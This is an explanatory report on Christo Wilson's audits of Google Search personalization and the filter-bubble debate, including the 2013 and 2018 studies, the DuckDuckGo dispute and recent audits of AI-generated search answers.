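# Christo Wilson on filter bubbles and how much personalization algorithms matter

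## What is a filter bubble, and what does Christo Wilson say about it?

A filter bubble forms when an algorithm narrows what a person sees online by selecting content to fit that person's past behavior or inferred views. Eli Pariser, an American activist and former executive director of the advocacy group MoveOn.org, popularized the term in his 2011 book, *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser claimed that search engines and social networks had quietly stopped showing everyone the same things. Many journalists and politicians have since used the idea to explain political polarization, Brexit and the election of Donald Trump.

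Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, has been testing one part of the filter bubble idea since 2012: whether Google Search gives Democrats and Republicans different political results, each tilted toward what the searcher already believes. Wilson says it does not. He thinks people do end up reading partisan news, but mostly because they choose it. He bases this on studies he wrote with other researchers, most of which had other lead authors, chiefly Anikó Hannák and Ronald Robertson. His interpretation of a paper sometimes differs slightly from its findings.

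### Pariser's argument

Pariser got the idea from a Google blog post announcing personalized search for everyone. He had assumed that all users got the same authoritative results, so he tried a search alongside a friend. He recalled in The Marginalian's 2011 interview *The Filter Bubble* that their results were almost entirely different.

In Pariser's argument, a platform first collects whatever it can about a user. A Google engineer told him that the company looked at 57 signals, including location and type of computer, even when the user had not logged in. The platform's software uses this data to guess what the user likes, then fills the page with whatever that user is most likely to click. The motive is commercial. In the book extract in *The Filter Bubble* from Who Built America?, Pariser wrote that the company with the most relevant and appealing results will get the most users and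 the most ad views. Each click is added to the user's record and shifts the next guess a little further in the same direction.

The philosophers Figà Talamanca and Arfini (2022), in *Through the Newsfeed Glass*, retell Pariser's example of how this could turn political. Someone has Facebook friends on the left and on the right but clicks more often on posts from the left-leaning friends. The software responds by showing more of those posts and fewer from the right. The user then has fewer chances to click on anything conservative, which seems to confirm the software's guess about what they prefer. Eventually the conservative posts disappear from the feed without the user ever having decided to remove them.

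In *Eli Pariser* (2011), a radio interview on The Diane Rehm Show, Pariser contrasted personalization with turning on Fox or MSNBC, where viewers pick their filter and roughly know its slant. A filter bubble is invisible, hard to get out of, and not something people choose.

Pariser also complained that personalization hides important news, a problem that has little to do with party. He told Rehm that stories about the war in Afghanistan will never get as many clicks as celebrity news, so software that selects stories for clicks will drop the war. Wilson's studies of partisanship test whether people stop seeing the other side, so they can't settle whether personalization buries serious news under gossip.

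The book opens with an anecdote from the spring of 2010, when oil from the Deepwater Horizon rig was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got links about the spill on her first page of results. The other got investment information, and nothing about the spill except a promotional ad from BP. Pariser told Rehm about a similar trial with "Egypt" during the protests there, in which one friend got results about the protests and the other got travel sites.

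Pariser's two searches can't show that personalization caused the difference. A search engine's results change all the time, especially during a news event, and two people with identical histories might also have received different pages that day. To rule this out, an experimenter has to measure how much results differ between identical users who search at the same moment. Researchers call that amount the noise floor, and only differences above it count as personalization. Pariser had no such baseline. He also couldn't tell which of the many differences between his friends, such as their locations and earlier searches, might have mattered. And he picked the example because it was striking, without counting the searches that returned the same results for both people.

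The anecdote is even weaker as evidence about politics. Pariser described the two women as similar, both educated, white, left-leaning and living in the Northeast. Even if Google tailored their results, it did not do so by political leaning.

### Filter bubble, echo chamber, selective exposure

People often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized "echo chamber" in 2001, a decade before Pariser's book. An echo chamber is a setting where most of what people see agrees with their views, largely because of their own choices. According to Figà Talamanca and Arfini, algorithms produce a filter bubble around an individual, whereas users build an echo chamber as a community and can do so offline. Selective exposure is an individual's tendency to choose agreeable information and avoid the rest.

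Suppose a Democrat and a Republican search Google for the same candidate's name at the same moment. If Google has put them in filter bubbles, each will see links tilted toward their own party. If selective exposure is at work, they can see identical links and will still click on different ones. An echo chamber might not show up in the search at all. To find one, a researcher would have to look at the accounts the two people follow and the sites they visit, and would expect most of these to match each person's views.

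These can strengthen one another. *Bioethics and artificial intelligence* treats the filter bubble as a mechanism that reinforces selective exposure, and in Pariser's account the software learns from a user's own clicks. A browsing history full of partisan news is therefore compatible with all three. To find out whether the algorithm is responsible, a researcher needs a record of both what the platform showed and what the person clicked.

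### How outsiders test a search engine

Google does not publish all the factors behind its rankings, so Wilson uses algorithm audits to study them. In an audit, researchers feed a closed system controlled inputs, or record real use, and compare the outputs to infer how the system behaves. On the *Algorithm Audits* page of his website, Wilson describes an audit as an independent check on whether a system works as its owner claims and whether it has hidden problems that could lead to unfairness or bias.

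Some companies cooperate with auditors. In 2020 the hiring-software firm pymetrics gave Wilson's team its source code and sample data, and paid for the audit, without learning in advance which tests the team would run. Researchers had no such access in the Google studies. Outside auditors can send the same query from several accounts at once and change one thing at a time, such as the account's history. This is good for finding causes, but the researchers choose the queries. They can also ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records what Google shows them in ordinary use. This captures real searches, but people with different politics may search for different things, which would make their results differ even without personalization.

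### Wilson's position

Wilson finished a PhD at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2012 and joined Northeastern the same year. He is now a professor and associate dean there, and helps run the National Internet Observatory, a large publicly funded panel of volunteers who share data about what they do online.

Wilson's most direct statement about filter bubbles is in *Statement on Research*, a May 2023 summary of his work (Wilson, 2023). He first describes the theory he means to test, which is that personalized political results show partisans only what fits their existing beliefs, and that this may increase polarization. This is narrower than Pariser's idea and much easier to check. Wilson then writes that two papers he co-wrote give a comprehensive picture that "Google Search is not creating partisan filter bubbles." One is a 2018 audit that ran the researchers' political queries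 through volunteers' browsers, and the other is a 2023 paper in *Nature* on what people searched for and clicked in everyday use.

Wilson repeated the point that month to the university's news service. "We've just never found this effect," he told Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*, referring to the idea that Google strongly personalizes what it shows people based on their partisanship. He called the *Nature* paper the latest iteration of the same finding, with better techniques, and Stening traces the finding back to the group's 2013 study. Wilson concluded that "we should probably be focusing on other kinds of problems."

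Wilson was talking about *strong* personalization *by partisanship*, which leaves room for weak effects and for personalization on other grounds, such as location. In the research statement he goes further, writing that after controls, Google gave all participants the same mix of center-left content. The *Nature* team did find a relationship between political leanings and how much partisan and unreliable news people saw, but called it "small and inconsistent", a phrase Stening quotes. The researchers also declined to call Google's algorithms "normatively unproblematic", because some participants saw highly partisan and unreliable news.

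No one on the team argued that a filter bubble in search is impossible. David Lazer, a political scientist and co-author, told Stening it was quite plausible that Google could favor the news sites each user already visits, and that this might make users happier. The team's evidence indicates that Google doesn't do this. The result describes how one company ran its product at the time, and the company could change it.

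Google has also funded Wilson, who names it in the 2023 statement among more than a dozen funders, including the National Science Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the European Commission. His 2026 CV lists one Google grant, $75,000 shared with a colleague for research on Android security and privacy between 2019 and 2021. He put his grants and contracts between tenure and May 2023 at $17.5 million. The Google grant came after the 2013 and 2018 studies, but it overlaps with the 2020 data collection for the *Nature* paper. The connection should be disclosed, though it's a fairly weak reason to doubt the results.

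### The other kinds of problems

Wilson thinks algorithms can cause harm. In a public lecture at Northeastern a month before the *Nature* paper, he called for more transparency and oversight. Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern professor explores the harms linked to algorithmic systems* (2023) reports that he "debunked" (the reporter's word) the partisan filter bubble and discovered that Amazon and travel sites sometimes place higher-priced products and fares more prominently than better deals. The outlet's earlier profile, *Northeastern professor who makes tech company algorithms transparent recognized* (2019), describes a glitch he found in Uber's algorithm that mistakenly charged some customers more than others. In his research statement, he also raises racial and gender discrimination by systems that learn from biased data.

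Wilson also takes some worries about personalization seriously. When Delta denied in 2025 that it used or planned individual fares based on personal data, he told Northeastern Global News (2025) that it had sounded very much like personalized pricing to him. *A Normative Framework for Assessing the Information Curation Algorithms of the Internet* (Lazer, Swire-Thompson and Wilson, 2023) still lists political polarization among the harms to check for, along with inaccurate information, discrimination and damage to competition.

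Wilson is not known to have publicly retracted or revised his view on partisan filter bubbles since 2023. He has mostly moved on to other topics. His CV lists no later paper with filter bubbles or partisan search results in its title, and the recent entries deal with online tracking, manipulative interface design and Amazon's marketplace. His comments on Google in these years have been critical. After a US judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a search monopoly, Wilson told Mello-Klein, in *NULab Faculty Christo Wilson on Google's Online Search Monopoly*, that being the starting point for so many searches gives the company "enormous power to shape what you're shown." This is consistent with his earlier position, since a company can steer everyone in the same direction without sorting them by party.

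The closest he has come to the old question is a study of AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google began placing above its links in 2024. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann, Wilson and colleagues ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. They found no evidence that the answers echoed a positive or negative slant in the question. But they varied the wording of the query and not the identity of the person asking, so this was not a test of personalization. They also found that when an AI Overview appeared together with an older type of answer box, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases.

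Google's conversational AI Mode can now draw on a user's Gmail, according to Silva (2026) in *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy*. Wilson's 2023 remarks are based on data from before AI Mode existed.

### Axel Bruns's objection to the concept

Axel Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, is also skeptical of filter bubbles, but he objects to the concept itself. In *Filter bubble*, Bruns (2019) complains that Pariser never properly defined the term and that Sunstein did no better with "echo chamber". Researchers therefore had to invent their own definitions, so one team could report clear evidence of filter bubbles while another, measuring something different, found the opposite.

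On search, Bruns cites three studies from 2018, two of them in Germany, in which users with different politics or interests got largely overlapping results. On social media, he relies more on argument. He grants that like-minded clusters are easy to find there, but says a real bubble would also require people to avoid everyone else, and mostly they don't. He cites research in which readers of white supremacist sites were more likely than ordinary news readers to visit the *New York Times*, and a study of the United States between 1996 and 2016 in which polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Bruns calls the debate a moral panic that lets politicians and news organizations blame technology for their own lost audiences. He argues that the filter that matters is in people's heads, since partisans see the opposing material but read it as hostile.

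Some of this goes beyond what Wilson has claimed. Bruns concludes that algorithmic shaping cannot be the cause of polarization. That is a strong conclusion to draw from evidence that people see diverse content, because a feed could still make people angrier by what it puts first. Later experiments on social media have had mixed results. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated YouTube recommendations for nearly 9,000 participants and found only limited effects. But another experiment found that social media could shift partisan feeling in one week by as much as that feeling usually changes in three years, according to Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*.

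Bruns and Wilson define the term differently. Bruns proposes that a filter bubble exists when a group of people choose to communicate with each other and exclude outsiders. Comparing Google results could neither find nor rule out a filter bubble of that kind. Wilson's definition includes the algorithm, so he can test for a filter bubble by comparing what Google shows to different people.

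## How much did Google personalize search results, and on what basis?

Pariser compared his friends' searches without a baseline for how much results vary for reasons other than personalization. Wilson's group spent much of its first study working out how to measure that variation. Anikó Hannák, then a doctoral student at Northeastern, led the study, which the team carried out in the fall of 2012 and published in 2013.

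### Separating personalization from noise

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues listed several reasons other than personalization that search results can differ. Google constantly adds pages to its index, and its data centers may hold slightly different versions of that index. Google also runs experiments that alter some users' results to see whether they click more.

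A search can also affect the results of the next one, an effect the team called carry-over. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, Google returned results about the chain in Hawaii as well as the Boston store. A search for "test" followed by "touring" brought up pages about the Turing test. To measure how long this lasted, the researchers ran both searches in one browser and only the second in another. When the two searches were less than ten minutes apart, the browsers shared about seven in ten results for the second search. After ten minutes the effect disappeared.

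The researchers therefore had all their accounts send each query at the same moment, then wait 11 minutes before the next. They directed the traffic to one fixed Google address, so that a single data center answered, and sent it from neighboring internet addresses unless they were testing location. They also duplicated one account in each experiment. The two accounts had the same settings and did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise.

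As an invented example of the subtraction, suppose a user's fifth link differs from a control account's fifth link in 30 of 100 searches, and two control accounts' fifth links differ from each other in 18 of 100. Subtracting the 18% noise floor from 30% leaves 12 percentage points for personalization. The researchers can calculate this overall rate, but they can't tell which of the 30 differences were due to personalization.

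The team compared whole pages using the Jaccard index, which is the number of links two pages share divided by the number of distinct links across both. For example, if two pages of ten links share nine, there are 11 distinct links, so the index is 9/11, or about 0.82. The index ranges from 0 for pages with no links in common to 1 for pages with the same links. It ignores order, so the team also counted how many insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps it would take to turn one list into the other.

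### What 200 real users saw

The team recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each logged in to their own Google account and let a web page run 80 searches. As controls, the team ran each search at the same time from two nearly empty Google accounts.

The users' results differed from the controls' 11.7 percentage points more often than the controls' differed from each other. Hannák and colleagues called this "extensive personalization". Personalization was weaker near the top of the page, where most people look. Store chains such as Gap and Home Depot were among the most personalized queries, along with "greece" and "human rights", while factual questions like "what is gout" were among the least. Much of the difference came from location. People got different branches of the same store, even though all their searches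 passed through the researchers' server and seemed to come from one place.

The team described 11.7 points as a lower bound because their setup forced users onto an unencrypted version of Google, which switched off some kinds of personalization. But the setup may have pushed the figure up, because the control accounts used the encrypted version. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in an extended article also called *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, compared the two versions using browsers with no history. The average Jaccard index was 0.95, against 0.998 for two encrypted browsers. Some of the 11.7 points could therefore come from the difference in connection rather than from personalization.

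### Which facts about a user mattered

The researchers didn't know the real users' full histories, so they couldn't tell what Google based its personalization on. To find out, they created new accounts that differed in only one respect and had each run the same 120 queries every day for a week. Ten of the queries were political, such as "Obama Jobs Plan", and ten were about news outlets.

Only location and being logged in measurably changed the results. Pages requested from different states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91. Hannák and colleagues described this as a difference of about one result per page, but if both pages have ten links, 0.91 means one replaced link on roughly every second page. Logged-in users got the same links as users without cookies, but in a different order, with about two of them moved.

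Changing the browser, the operating system, or the age or gender on the account made no difference beyond noise. An account's history made no difference either. The team built histories from lists of websites popular with people of a particular gender, age, income, education or ethnicity. Some accounts searched for the names of these sites, some also clicked on the results, and others browsed the sites directly. They all got much the same results as accounts with no history. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that Google might use a person's history only for the few minutes in which one search carries over to the next.

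The 2017 article describes a more direct test of Pariser's mechanism, in which software learns from clicks and shows more of the same. The team assigned each of ten accounts a well-known news site. One account ran news searches 24 times a day for 30 days and clicked on foxnews.com whenever it appeared in the top ten. If Google had learned from those clicks, Fox News should have risen in that account's results. On average, the assigned sites ranked almost exactly where they did for a control account that clicked on nothing. The boxes of news stories in Google's results were also nearly identical across accounts.

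These results would be hard to reconcile with a fast and simple feedback loop from clicks to rankings. A slower one could have gone undetected, because these accounts had at most a month of history, while real users build up years of it.

The extension also covered Bing, where results for 100 users differed from the controls by 15.8 percentage points more than the noise floor. "Job creation", "tax cuts" and "abortion" were among the most personalized queries, but the team again found no effect except from login and location when it used purpose-built accounts. The article came out four years after the original, but its data are hardly newer, because the team ran all the experiments in fall 2012 and spring 2013.

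### Was this already a "no filter bubble" finding?

The 2013 study did not test for partisan filter bubbles, though readers could take Wilson's 2023 remark that later work repeats its finding to mean that it had ruled them out. None of the accounts had a Democratic or Republican history, and the team did not compare real users by party. The researchers also counted only whether links differed, without comparing the content of the linked pages. They wrote that "we cannot claim the absence of personalization", because Google might have used some trait they hadn't thought to vary.

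The study could easily have left readers in 2013 more worried about filter bubbles. The group's web page about it, Northeastern University's *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, reports "a considerable amount of personalization" and lists political issues among the most personalized queries. In the paper, politics is the most personalized category.

Political results may have varied more in that ranking simply because they were noisier. The team pooled all the experiments with purpose-built accounts, including those on browsers and gender that had found no personalization, and didn't subtract the noise floor. The real-user list did account for noise, however, and "greece" and "human rights" still made its top ten.

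The 2013 study supports part of Wilson's later position. To create a partisan filter bubble, Google would need some way to tailor results to a person's politics. The most obvious way is to use past searches and clicks, but these had no detectable effect on the results for the accounts in the study. Google could still have done it through location, because where people live is a rough guide to how they vote.

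### Location as a stand-in for politics

Kliman-Silver, Hannák and colleagues, in *Location, Location, Location* (2015), tested the effect of location by sending false GPS coordinates to the mobile version of Google. They chose 59 places: the centers of 22 states, 22 counties in Ohio, and 15 voting districts in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, about a mile apart on average. They picked Ohio because it was a political battleground. From each place they ran 240 queries: 33 for local things like "bank" or "hospital", 87 for controversial topics like "gay marriage", and 120 for politicians' names. They sent every query twice at the same moment to measure noise, and cleared all cookies after each one.

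For local queries, 18–34% of the results varied by place, and the differences grew with distance. For controversial topics and politicians, the differences were so close to the noise floor that the researchers found it hard to attribute them to personalization. However, results for "Bill Johnson" and "Tim Ryan" varied more than those for other politicians, probably because many people have those names. "Republican party" and "politics" were among the most personalized of the controversial terms, perhaps because such broad terms bring up local organizations.

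Some voting districts got similar results to each other, but none of the 25 demographic features the team checked, including income, education and ethnic makeup, explained the similarity. In 2015, moving from one part of the country to another would have changed a person's results for "school" a great deal but their results for "abortion" very little.

### Online shops did tailor results

When researchers fail to find an effect, their method may be too crude to detect it. But the group's study of online shops used much the same method, with twin accounts and simultaneous searches, and found personalization, including some based on history.

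In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannák, Soeller and colleagues tested 16 retail and travel sites using 300 real users and accounts created for the study. They found some form of personalization on nine of the sites. They distinguished price discrimination, where people see different prices for the same item, from price steering, where a site changes which products people see or their order.

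Cheaptickets and Orbitz offered lower hotel prices to logged-in members. Home Depot and Travelocity changed results for people on mobile devices. Priceline changed its hotel results based on what a user had previously clicked on and bought. The team had looked for this kind of effect on Google but had not found it.

Expedia and Hotels.com steered some users toward more expensive hotels, but didn't tailor this to anyone's tastes. Hannák (2016) explains in her thesis, *Personalization in Online Services*, that Expedia sorted people into groups at random, and someone who cleared their cookies could land in a different group. Wilson told Science News, in *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits* (2014), that he was most surprised that "everyone's doing something different."

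### What Google says it personalizes now

Hannák and colleagues warned in 2013 that their findings might not hold for long, because search engines keep changing. Google now describes a product quite different from the one they measured. By August 2026, its help page *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* listed age, gender, home and work addresses, saved and liked items, and activity on Google's sites among the information it can use to personalize results. For example, Google will move tennis-related results up for someone who often searches for "tennis". The page doesn't mention political views, though a record of the articles a person liked could reveal them.

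Google also plays down how much personalization matters. In a companion help page, it says that time is perhaps one of the biggest reasons results vary between people, and it also mentions differences between data centers. The 2013 team had to control for both. Google says it personalizes only some results, and that the effect is sometimes too small to move any of them. A note at the bottom of the results page tells users whether the results are personalized, and a "Try without" link shows the version without personalization. With personalization turned off, Google still uses location, language, device type and recent searches.

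These pages describe what Google can do but give no figures for how often it does so. They don't show that the 2013 result was wrong, but that result isn't a reliable description of Google in 2026.

Google has taken personalization further in its AI-written answers. In August 2025 it announced that AI Mode, its conversational search tool, could use a person's past conversations and the places they had searched for or tapped on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's AI Mode Checking For Personalized Information* (2026). At the time, this applied only to people who had opted in to an experiment. On November 23, 2026, Google vice president Robby Stein announced in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* that users could also connect Google Wallet, and later Google Drive and the Gemini app. These connections are optional, but Google is also starting to tailor AI Mode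 and AI Overviews to users' recent searches, as Newsroom America reported in *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). Users can turn this off in their settings.

### Recent audits of AI answers

Evidence about Google's links doesn't necessarily apply to its AI-generated answers. Grossman (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini model on 11,500 queries and found that their sources overlapped very little, with an average Jaccard index below 0.2.

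AI answers are also much noisier than search results were. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of how AI search tools recommend brands, gave the tools short descriptions of an imaginary user. When the researchers repeated a question with the same description, the overlap between the sources, measured by the Jaccard index, was only 0.39 on GPT, 0.33 on Perplexity and 0.23 on Gemini. Changing the description lowered it by a further 0.065 to 0.080. Comparing two friends' AI answers today would therefore show even less about personalization than comparing the searches of Pariser's friends did.

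The audit most directly relevant to politics is Hagar's *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026). Hagar asked six language models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections while varying a short stored note, or "memory", about the user. Every model got the same search results for a given question, regardless of the note. When the note identified the user as a Republican, or as someone who distrusted the mainstream media, the models cited sources further to the right. The distrust note also raised citations of sources presenting misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 percentage points.

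The slant in this experiment came entirely from which sources the models cited, so an audit that only compared lists of links, as the Google studies did, would have missed it. But Hagar used open test software and wrote the notes by hand, so the experiment shows how language models can behave when told a user's politics, not whether Google's AI Mode infers anything similar from a person's searches or uses it.

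## Did Democrats and Republicans get different political results from Google?

The 2013 study didn't compare Democrats with Republicans. Wilson and his colleagues first did that in two 2018 papers, both based on search results they collected around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Ronald Robertson, then a PhD student at Northeastern, led both papers. The April paper measured how much Google personalized political results, and the November paper measured whether the results leaned left or right.

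### Two windows on one computer

For their April 2018 paper, *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson recruited 187 people in the United States through two websites that pay study participants. They collected data on six dates between January 19 and February 17, with a new group of 14 to 46 people each time. Participants answered questions about their politics, rated Trump on a scale from -5 to 5, and installed a Chrome extension.

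The extension ran the same searches at the same time in a normal window and an incognito window. The normal window had the person's cookies, Google login and search history. Incognito mode withholds existing cookies from websites, so the researchers treated the incognito results as what Google would show a stranger. They counted any difference between the two sets of results as personalization.

The team chose 21 search terms, including "Donald Trump", "Democrat", "conservative" and "Russia". For each term, the extension also ran the four searches that Google's autocomplete suggested, for up to 105 searches per person. The team collected 15,337 pairs of results pages, about three-quarters of them from the suggested searches.

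Everyone got the same four suggestions for "2017 US President", but the team counted 69 different ones for "China". Both of a person's windows ran the same search, so this variation doesn't distort the comparison. But if Google had suggested different searches to Democrats and Republicans, the comparison would have missed it.

### How much did the two windows differ?

In 2013 the group had mainly used the Jaccard index, which ignores the order of links. This time the researchers wanted a measure that gives more weight to the top of the page, where people click most. They chose rank-biased overlap, or RBO. It takes the share of links that two lists have in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, then averages these shares with less weight at each step:

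RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

A₃, for example, is the share of the top three links that the lists have in common. The number p sets how slowly the weights shrink. The researchers used click data to set p at 0.938, which gives the first 13 results 80.4% of the weight. They defined personalization as 1 − RBO, so 0 means the two pages are identical and 1 means they have nothing in common.

Suppose two long lists match except for the first link. With this value of p, they score about 0.18. If only the tenth link differs, they score about 0.03. The Jaccard index would be the same in both cases.

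By this measure, Robertson and colleagues found that personalization of political searches was "relatively low". It was 19.3% higher for people who were logged in to Google, which fits the login effect from 2013. That figure is a relative increase on a small amount, not a share of the links on the page. People who regularly used more of Google's services also got slightly more personalization.

Democrats, Republicans and others did not differ overall in how much personalization they got (p = 0.87, meaning chance alone would very often produce differences this large). The team also found no significant party differences for any of the 21 search terms.

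Other comparisons did show differences. Personalization varied with people's ratings of Trump and was highest for those with mild opinions, who had rated him -1 or 1. This intrigued the researchers because, in earlier experiments, biased search rankings had most easily swayed people with such weak preferences. The parties also differed significantly on four of the six dates. Personalization was highest on January 20, at 37.6% above its February 17 level. January 20 was inauguration day, though the paper calls it the day after.

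The p-values make these differences look more certain than they are. The test statistics are far too large to have come from 187 data points, so the researchers must have counted each pair of pages as a separate observation. But each person contributed about 82 pairs on average, and if Google personalizes someone's results heavily, it probably does so across many of their searches. A few unusual participants could therefore have created a gap between the parties on a single date. Because each date had a new group of people, the decline after January 20 might also partly reflect who took part. The overall finding of no party difference doesn't have this problem, because counting every pair made a difference easier to detect and the researchers still didn't find one.

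The extension also opened only one incognito window, so the researchers could not compare it with an identical second one to measure how much results varied without personalization. Some of the personalization they measured may have been this noise.

### The amount of personalization doesn't show its direction

A score of 0.18 measures how different two pages are, but not whether the normal page is further left or right than the incognito one. Suppose Google gives a Democrat an extra link from MSNBC and a Republican an extra link from Fox News in the same position. Both would get the same personalization score, even though this is what a partisan filter bubble would look like. Or suppose Republicans get more personalization because they use Google Maps more, and the extra changes have no political slant. The parties' scores would then differ without any filter bubble.

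So the p-value of 0.87 is very weak evidence about filter bubbles. The low overall amount of personalization is better evidence, because Google can't slant a page much by changing only a little of it. But this argument works only if the results in the incognito window weren't personalized.

Robertson and colleagues recommended that future research compare the parties more directly by having members of different parties in the same region run the same searches at the same time.

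### Which way did the results lean?

To measure which way the results leaned politically, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) gave each website a partisan audience score. Their November paper, *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, used the same 187 people's results. They calculated the scores from a large panel of Twitter users who were registered voters, comparing the fraction of Republicans who had shared links to a site with the fraction of Democrats who had.

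If 2% of the Republicans and 1% of the Democrats had shared links to a site, its score would be (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or about 0.33. A site that only Democrats shared would get −1, and one that only Republicans shared would get 1. Using fractions of each party, rather than the number of people, keeps the scores from leaning left just because the panel has more Democrats. According to Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*, DailyKos is near the Democratic end of the scale and Conservative Review is near the Republican end. Robertson and colleagues left sites with fewer than 50 shares out of the public version of the scores, since a handful of tweets could push such a site to either extreme.

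The researchers could average these scores across the links on a page to get its overall lean. If Google were creating partisan filter bubbles, Republicans' pages would lean further right than Democrats' pages for the same search. The researchers found "little evidence" of this.

The researchers found that links near the bottom of the page leaned further left than links near the top, so Google's ranking shifted the average to the right when they gave the top links more weight. For example, a hypothetical page with three links that score -0.1, -0.2 and -0.3 from top to bottom has a plain average of -0.2. If the top link gets 50% of the weight, the second 30% and the third 20%, the average becomes -0.17, which is further right but still left of center. This fits Wilson's later summary that Google showed everyone the same mix of center-left content.

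Google can apply the same order to everybody, so the ranking effect is not a filter bubble. It also does not show that Google favors conservatives, because a ranking formula that rewards popularity or freshness could produce it by accident. The lean varied with the search term and the type of result, such as an ordinary link or an answer box.

The score measures who shares a site, not its content, so a conservative column in a newspaper popular with Democrats counts as left-leaning. The score also ignores the snippets of text that Google shows under each link. A later study co-written by Wilson, *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), compared snippets with the pages they came from and found that the snippets generally amplified partisanship. Two results pages with the same average score could therefore look quite different politically.

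### Trump's accusation and Wilson's answer

On August 28, 2018, between the publication of the two papers, Trump tweeted that Google had rigged its results for "Trump News" so that almost all the stories were bad. He said that conservative outlets were being shut out and that 96% of the results came from left-wing media. That figure came from the conservative website PJ Media, which had sorted the outlets in Google's results into left-wing and right-wing.

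In Northeastern University's *Before Trump's angry tweet, he should have searched Google for Northeastern's research*, Wilson responded that the difference between normal and incognito windows was "maybe one or two changes on the page at most". He said there "really were not significant differences between Democrats and Republicans" and that "we're all seeing the same stuff". He thought Google deserved scrutiny, but called the claim that it was so liberal that it silenced conservatives "a bridge too far".

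This is a fair summary of the April paper's overall result by party. It leaves out the differences by date and by opinion of Trump, but those were so weak that the omission doesn't matter much. The bigger problem is that the April paper doesn't address Trump's accusation. He said that Google showed everyone results slanted against him, which could be true even if Democrats and Republicans saw the same results.

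The November paper is more relevant because it measured lean. It found that the ranking shifted results to the right, which counts against the idea that Google was pushing conservative sites down the page. But it can't settle the matter, because even a left-leaning page wouldn't prove that Google suppressed anything. There might be more left-leaning news on the web, or more links to it. Techdirt's *Actual Research On Political Bias In Search Results Would Be Useful* (2018) discussed an analysis of the sites on PJ Media's list, in which the left-wing ones published far more and so attracted more links. Google's ranking relies heavily on links from other sites, so these outlets could rank well even if Google ignored their politics.

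Other researchers have tested for this kind of bias more directly. A team at Stanford University (2019) looked at the news sources on the first page of Google results for candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. They also scored these sources by who shared them on Twitter, using a scale that Harvard researchers had built from about 44,000 users, and found no bias for or against either party. That supports Wilson's conclusion better than the study he cited does. Still, Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues, who audited Google and Bing before the 2024 elections, wrote in *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) that it had been unclear until then whether search engines treated sources differently by political leaning.

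### Does incognito mode remove personalization?

In December 2018 the search company DuckDuckGo published *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"*, a study that seemed to contradict Wilson. In the study, 87 volunteers in the United States searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at 9 p.m. Eastern time on June 24, first in private mode while logged out, then in normal mode.

Most of the 76 people on desktop computers saw a page that nobody else saw. In private mode, 68% did for "gun control", 57% for "immigration" and 92% for "vaccinations". The figures for normal mode were similar. Across the group, the ordinary links for "gun control" came from 19 websites, although a page usually has about ten such links. DuckDuckGo concluded that it was impossible to use Google without being in its filter bubble.

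The percentages make the differences sound bigger than they were. A page counted as unique if nobody else got the same links, news stories and videos in the same order, so swapping two links was enough. The study had no duplicate accounts to measure noise, and DuckDuckGo published no comparison by party. The company argued that Google's own experiments couldn't explain the variation, because an experiment would leave most people with the same results. That argument depends on Google running few experiments at a time, and it doesn't rule out differences between data centers.

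DuckDuckGo also stood to gain from the result, because it competes with Google and advertises itself as the search engine that doesn't track its users. Its methods therefore deserve a careful check, though it did publish its data and code.

Google disputed the conclusion. In Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating 'filter bubble'*, Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, calls heavy personalization a myth and says results usually differ because of location, language, device or timing. Bach (2018) reports in *Google's 'Filter Bubble' Can Manipulate Your Search Results, Study Suggests* that Google also said its results could change by the second, and that it didn't use signed-in search history to personalize incognito searches. Google has an obvious interest here too. The disagreement was also partly about definitions, because Wilson's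 group counts location as personalization and Google doesn't.

Location probably doesn't explain all of the variation. DuckDuckGo replaced every local link with the same placeholder, and the variation barely changed. It found very few local links for "gun control" and none for "immigration". Timing is a better candidate, since 87 volunteers searching by hand can't all have searched at exactly the same time.

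The most useful part of the study is its comparison of windows. DuckDuckGo counted how many changes it would take to turn one list of links into another:

| Search | Same person, normal and private | Two random people, both private |
|---|---|---|
| "gun control" | 1.03 | 2.89 |
| "immigration" | 1.38 | 3.28 |
| "vaccinations" | 2.23 | 4.97 |

The first column is close to Wilson's "one or two changes on the page", so both studies found little difference when one person switched to incognito. Wilson took this as a sign that Google barely personalizes political results, but DuckDuckGo thought that Google was still recognizing people in private mode, from their internet address or the technical details of their browser, and tailoring the results in both windows the same way.

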